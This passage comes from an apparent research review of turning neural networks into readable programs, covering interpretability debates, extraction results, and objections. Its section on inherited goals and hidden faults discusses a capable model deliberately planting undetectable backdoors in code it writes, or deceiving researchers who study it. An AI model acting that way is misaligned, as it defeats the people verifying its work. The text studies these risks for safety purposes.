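All of these proposals assume that a program is easier to understand than a network. John Wentworth disputes this in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). His example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet and slippery. The mathematics doesn't use the words, so the model would work exactly as before if random strings replaced "rain" and "sprinkler", but a reader would no longer know what it was about. Wentworth argues that interpretability is the problem of connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world, and that this is as hard for logic as for networks. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), by Zachary Lipton, questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks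 are not.

The evidence from small programs partly supports him. The Ms. Pac-Man tree with unnamed features is easy to follow, but a reader learns almost nothing about the game from it. MIPS provides an even clearer example. It produced two short Python programs that add up the last five numbers in a list. One stores the five numbers and adds them, which is easy to understand. The other, which MIPS extracted without first simplifying the network, is harder to understand, with lines such as "next e = a + b − e − 187".

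Labels can be informative, though. Kohler and colleagues could repair their Pong program because its labels referred to positions that an engineer can check. New quantities generated by a search or a network are harder to interpret because they have no names.

A system's size also affects how easy it is to interpret. A review comment on Wentworth's post accepts his main point but calls the title too strong. A system that does a task with five unlabelled numbers is plainly easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000, but the difference between a trillion and a quadrillion hardly matters because nobody can understand either system.

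Another reply is that people understand some large symbolic systems better than networks, even though no individual understands the whole system. Examples are the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software for producing images, and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator. These show that size alone doesn't make code opaque. But people wrote them, dividing the work into parts that made sense to them and naming those parts. Its proponents concede that automatic program synthesis is still in its infancy. None of the methods described above has extracted a program of that size from a network, let alone one with such a helpful structure. In the reinforcement-learning results, the larger programs were harder to read.

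### A program as complicated as the network

A program that could do everything a large network does might be as hard to understand as the network. But according to the forum post, if no understandable program exists for some job, such as running a company, then mechanistic interpretability can't fully explain a network that does the job either, because a complete explanation would amount to such a program. Anyone who hopes for a complete explanation of the network should therefore accept that an understandable program for the job is possible.

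This is a good reply to someone who favours complete explanations of networks, but it doesn't show that either project will succeed. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of mechanistic interpretability, lists the complexity of the largest models and the limits of human comprehension among the field's open problems. Interpretability can also be useful without being complete. A tool that reliably detected one dangerous behaviour would be valuable even if most of the network remained unexplained, while a replacement program has to perform the network's whole task.

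### Whether developers would accept the loss

Developers may also refuse to use a program that performs worse than their network. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that there should be no loss in performance is true in one sense, because a network is itself a program, so an exact copy always exists. But it is hard to find a copy that is also easy to read or verify. Orfanos and Lelis's exact translations can be far too large to read, and Huang and colleagues have to prune theirs to make it manageable.

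Reinforcement-learning experiments provide direct evidence, at least for small tasks, of how much performance developers would give up by deploying a readable program instead of a neural network. The loss ranged from none to much slower racing laps, and better training methods recovered part of it in several cases. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is weaker evidence about that loss because Google reported that the readable code also performed better than the neural alternative.

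In the forum post, some loss of performance is acceptable if it isn't too large. Tegmark and Omohundro would make accepting it compulsory. They compare their plan to drug regulation, in which a company must show that a product is safe before selling it, but under their plan the hardware would enforce the rule. Experiments on controllers can't settle whether governments could agree on such a rule.

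### Inherited goals and hidden faults

A program copied from a network can also reproduce the network's mistaken goals. This has already happened on a small scale: one program neglected the divers in Seaquest, and another favoured one goal in the ant maze. The researchers who corrected the Seaquest program already knew what was wrong.

These faults were accidental, but a capable model might hide one deliberately. One commenter on the forum post asks how anyone could safely use an AI they don't understand to write the program. According to the reply, a reader who can verify the program need not trust the AI that wrote it, but in practice the model must be willing to write code without backdoors that the reader can't detect. The reply's other argument is that writing software is a limited task that doesn't require a system with lasting goals of its own, so a safe programmer should be easier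 to build than a safe agent.

Tegmark and Omohundro assume that the program's author can't be trusted, so they rely on a proof that the program meets its specification. The proof protects against every fault the specification rules out, but no others. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to specify, and suggest starting with clearer ones, such as making it impossible to enter a computer without valid credentials. Microscope AI has a similar weakness, because a model that became deceptive before the tools detected any optimisation could mislead the people studying it.

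The controllers tested so far provide no evidence about whether reading a program would reveal deception by a more capable system, because the networks that taught them had no information about who would read the programs and no means of planning a deception. It would be more informative to have one group plant a fault in a program and another try to find it by reading the code.

### Abilities that may have no short program

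The most basic objection is that many abilities may not have a compact program. A commenter on the forum post points out that every known example of general intelligence, in brains and in networks, comes from a large and messy system, and none from an expert system. Another cites the everyday tasks of paraphrasing a sentence and judging whether a review is favourable. Such tasks have so many exceptions that a program might become a long list of special rules. Its failures would be transparent, but it would fail more often than a network.

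The post's author replies that expert systems have been held back mostly by the labour of building them. IBM's Watson, which the author calls impressive, took a large team four years. A fleet of language models might put the equivalent of 1,000 years of work into a program over a weekend. That could make it practical to write many rules, but someone would still have to read them, and inspecting so much work would take a long time.

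The extraction results are consistent with the objection, though they don't prove it. MIPS and RASP decompilation succeed on tasks such as addition and bracket matching, which people already knew how to program. Where extraction failed, a better method might have found a program. For instance, MIPS failed on the networks that found the most common number, although a programmer could write that function in a few lines.

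Reinforcement-learning experiments can't settle this question because they mostly avoid the abilities in dispute. Their programs usually leave perception to other software or another network. The tasks are also small. The racing network that Verma and colleagues replaced had roughly 720,000 weights between its main layers. Llama-3B has about three billion, and Hayes and colleagues could replace only a fraction of them. No experiment has yet produced readable code for an ability that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as open conversation.
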